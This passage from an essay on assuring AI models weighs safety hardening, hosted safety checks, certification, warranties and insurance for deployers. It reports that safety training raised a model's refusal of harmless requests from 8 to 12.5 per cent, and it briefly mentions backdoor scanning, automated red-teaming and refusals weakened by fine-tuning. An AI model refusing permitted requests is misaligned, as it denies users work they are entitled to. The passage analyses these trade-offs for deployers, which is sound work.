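Scale also trained a smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, to resist disguised requests for help with weapons and attacks. Scale measured the result with its own test, FORTRESS, which has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. A lower risk score is better.

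| Setting | Risk score before training | Risk score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Reasoning off | 56.4 | 38.1 |

The hardened model scored worse with reasoning off than the original did with reasoning on. A deployer that bought the hardened version and turned off reasoning to save time could therefore lose more safety than the hardening had added. In another of Scale's tests, Lightning pointed out a missing fact 86 per cent of the time with reasoning on and 37 per cent with it off.

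The first stage of training lowered the risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. Later stages lowered it to 15.3 but raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 8 to 12.5 per cent, or about 22 more of the 500. A defence agency might accept the extra refusals, while a company answering customers' questions might prefer to stop after the first stage.

### Checks built into hosting services

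Companies that fine-tune a model on a provider's computers get some checks automatically. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes extra checks for harmful content in the training data and in the finished model's answers, which apply to customers who fine-tune GPT-4o and related models on its Azure cloud. Testing the answers improves on screening the data alone, because training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. But the credit assistant and its loan data might well have passed both checks.

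A separate Microsoft service tests the customer's whole application, including its instructions and filters. One version of GPT-4o attacks the application, and another labels the risk in the application's replies from "very low" to "high". FoloToy could have used a service like this to test its teddy bear's software. If the application also runs on GPT-4o, though, all three models may miss the same risks.

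Azure also filters prompts and answers by default for content such as violence, sexual material and self-harm. These filters run outside the model, and the customer doesn't have to build them. But Microsoft lets customers reconfigure all of them, so a hospital that buys an assistant can't tell which filters are on just from knowing that it runs on Azure.

Microsoft scans well-known models in its catalogue for malware, backdoors and tampering. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* notes that the company doesn't claim to catch everything and leaves customers to decide which model providers to trust. Microsoft's *Securing generative AI models on Azure AI Foundry* advises customers to test any model as part of their complete system.

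A hosted check can also give different results over time. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a fine-tuned model had failed OpenAI's safety check, although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had issued an update to stop this from happening again. One complaint is weak evidence, but it shows why a pass is more useful if the provider states which version of the test it used.

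### Who pays the certifier

A certificate that covers what a deployer cares about can save the deployer from repeating an audit. The best-known AI certificate, for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, covers an organisation's management system. An auditor examines how the organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and deals with problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

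Such a certificate is some evidence that a developer works carefully, but it contains no refusal rate for any model. A certified developer could release a dozen models during those three years, and one of them could still cite applicants' religion. The clinic's supplier could use the certificate to ask the developer fewer questions about its procedures, but would still have to test the assistant.

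The organisation seeking the certificate pays the auditor, much as banks paid for the ratings on their mortgage securities. An independent buyer can pay instead. The cloud company Ubicloud commissioned *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) from another firm, Superagent.sh, and none of the three models' developers paid for it. The study found that all three open models did worse on safety tests than Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.8. Ubicloud paid for a study that any rival can read for free, which helps explain why it found hardly any similar studies.

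A certifier's losses from its own mistakes matter as much as who pays its fee. Suppose a certifier charges $40,000, its contract limits its liability to that fee, and a defect it misses costs the deployer $500,000. If more careful work would cut the chance of missing the defect by five percentage points, that work is worth $25,000 to the deployer but only $2,000 to the certifier. Concern for its reputation may make the certifier more careful than its liability alone would, as central bankers once expected would happen with the rating agencies.

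### Warranties and insurance

A warranty is a seller's promise about a product, with a remedy if the promise proves false. Most open models come without one. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the model "as is" and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose. The licence also allows anyone who passes the model on to sell a warranty, but only on their own behalf. A firm could test a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss and charge hospitals for a promise about its behaviour, but OpenAI would owe the hospitals nothing.

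The value of that promise depends on its wording and on the seller's assets. If the remedy is a refund of a $10,000 licence fee, a hospital facing a $500,000 claim still bears 98 per cent of the loss. A seller that keeps more of the risk has a stronger reason to test, as did the mortgage sellers who kept a stake in their pools.

Insurance comes closer to the buffer beneath a senior claim, because someone else agrees in advance to absorb certain losses. A policy might pay up to $250,000 of losses above the first $50,000. After a $500,000 loss, the insurer would pay $250,000 and the deployer would pay the other half. If such a loss has a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year, the insurer needs $5,000 a year to cover its average payment. If fine-tuning raises the chance to 15 per cent, the insurer needs $37,500 a year.

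The insurer therefore has a strong reason to find out whether the deployer has fine-tuned the model and, if so, to require tests or exclude the modified model from coverage. As with the junior claim on a pool of loans, whoever takes the losses now needs to investigate. A deployer can reasonably check less itself if the insurer investigates well, but it still has to read the policy's exclusions.

| What the deployer obtains | What it no longer needs to do | What it still needs to do |
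|---|---|---|
| Signature | Check whether anyone altered the file after signing | Test how the model behaves |
| Signed provenance record | Search for the model's ancestors, if it trusts the signer | Test what the model inherited |
| Certificate | Repeat the audit that the certificate covers | Check the scope, and test its own changes |
| Warranty | Set aside money for losses the seller will repay | Check the exclusions and the seller's finances |
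| Insurance | Set aside money for losses the insurer will repay | Meet the policy's conditions and pay the rest |

Warranties and insurance can pay the family of a child who received the wrong dose, if the family discovers the cause and makes a claim, but they can't prevent the injury. A deployer that cares about its patients therefore has a reason to test the model even when it is fully insured.

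Insurance is also weakest when many products fail at once. Suppose an insurer sells the policy above to 200 deployers, each with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a $500,000 loss, of which the policy covers $250,000. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about four claims a year, costing $1 million. If all 200 products use the same base model and fail together once in 50 years, the average cost is still $1 million a year, but the bad year costs $50 million. An insurer with $10 million could then pay each deployer only $50,000. To avoid this, the insurer would have to limit how many products it covers on any one base model.
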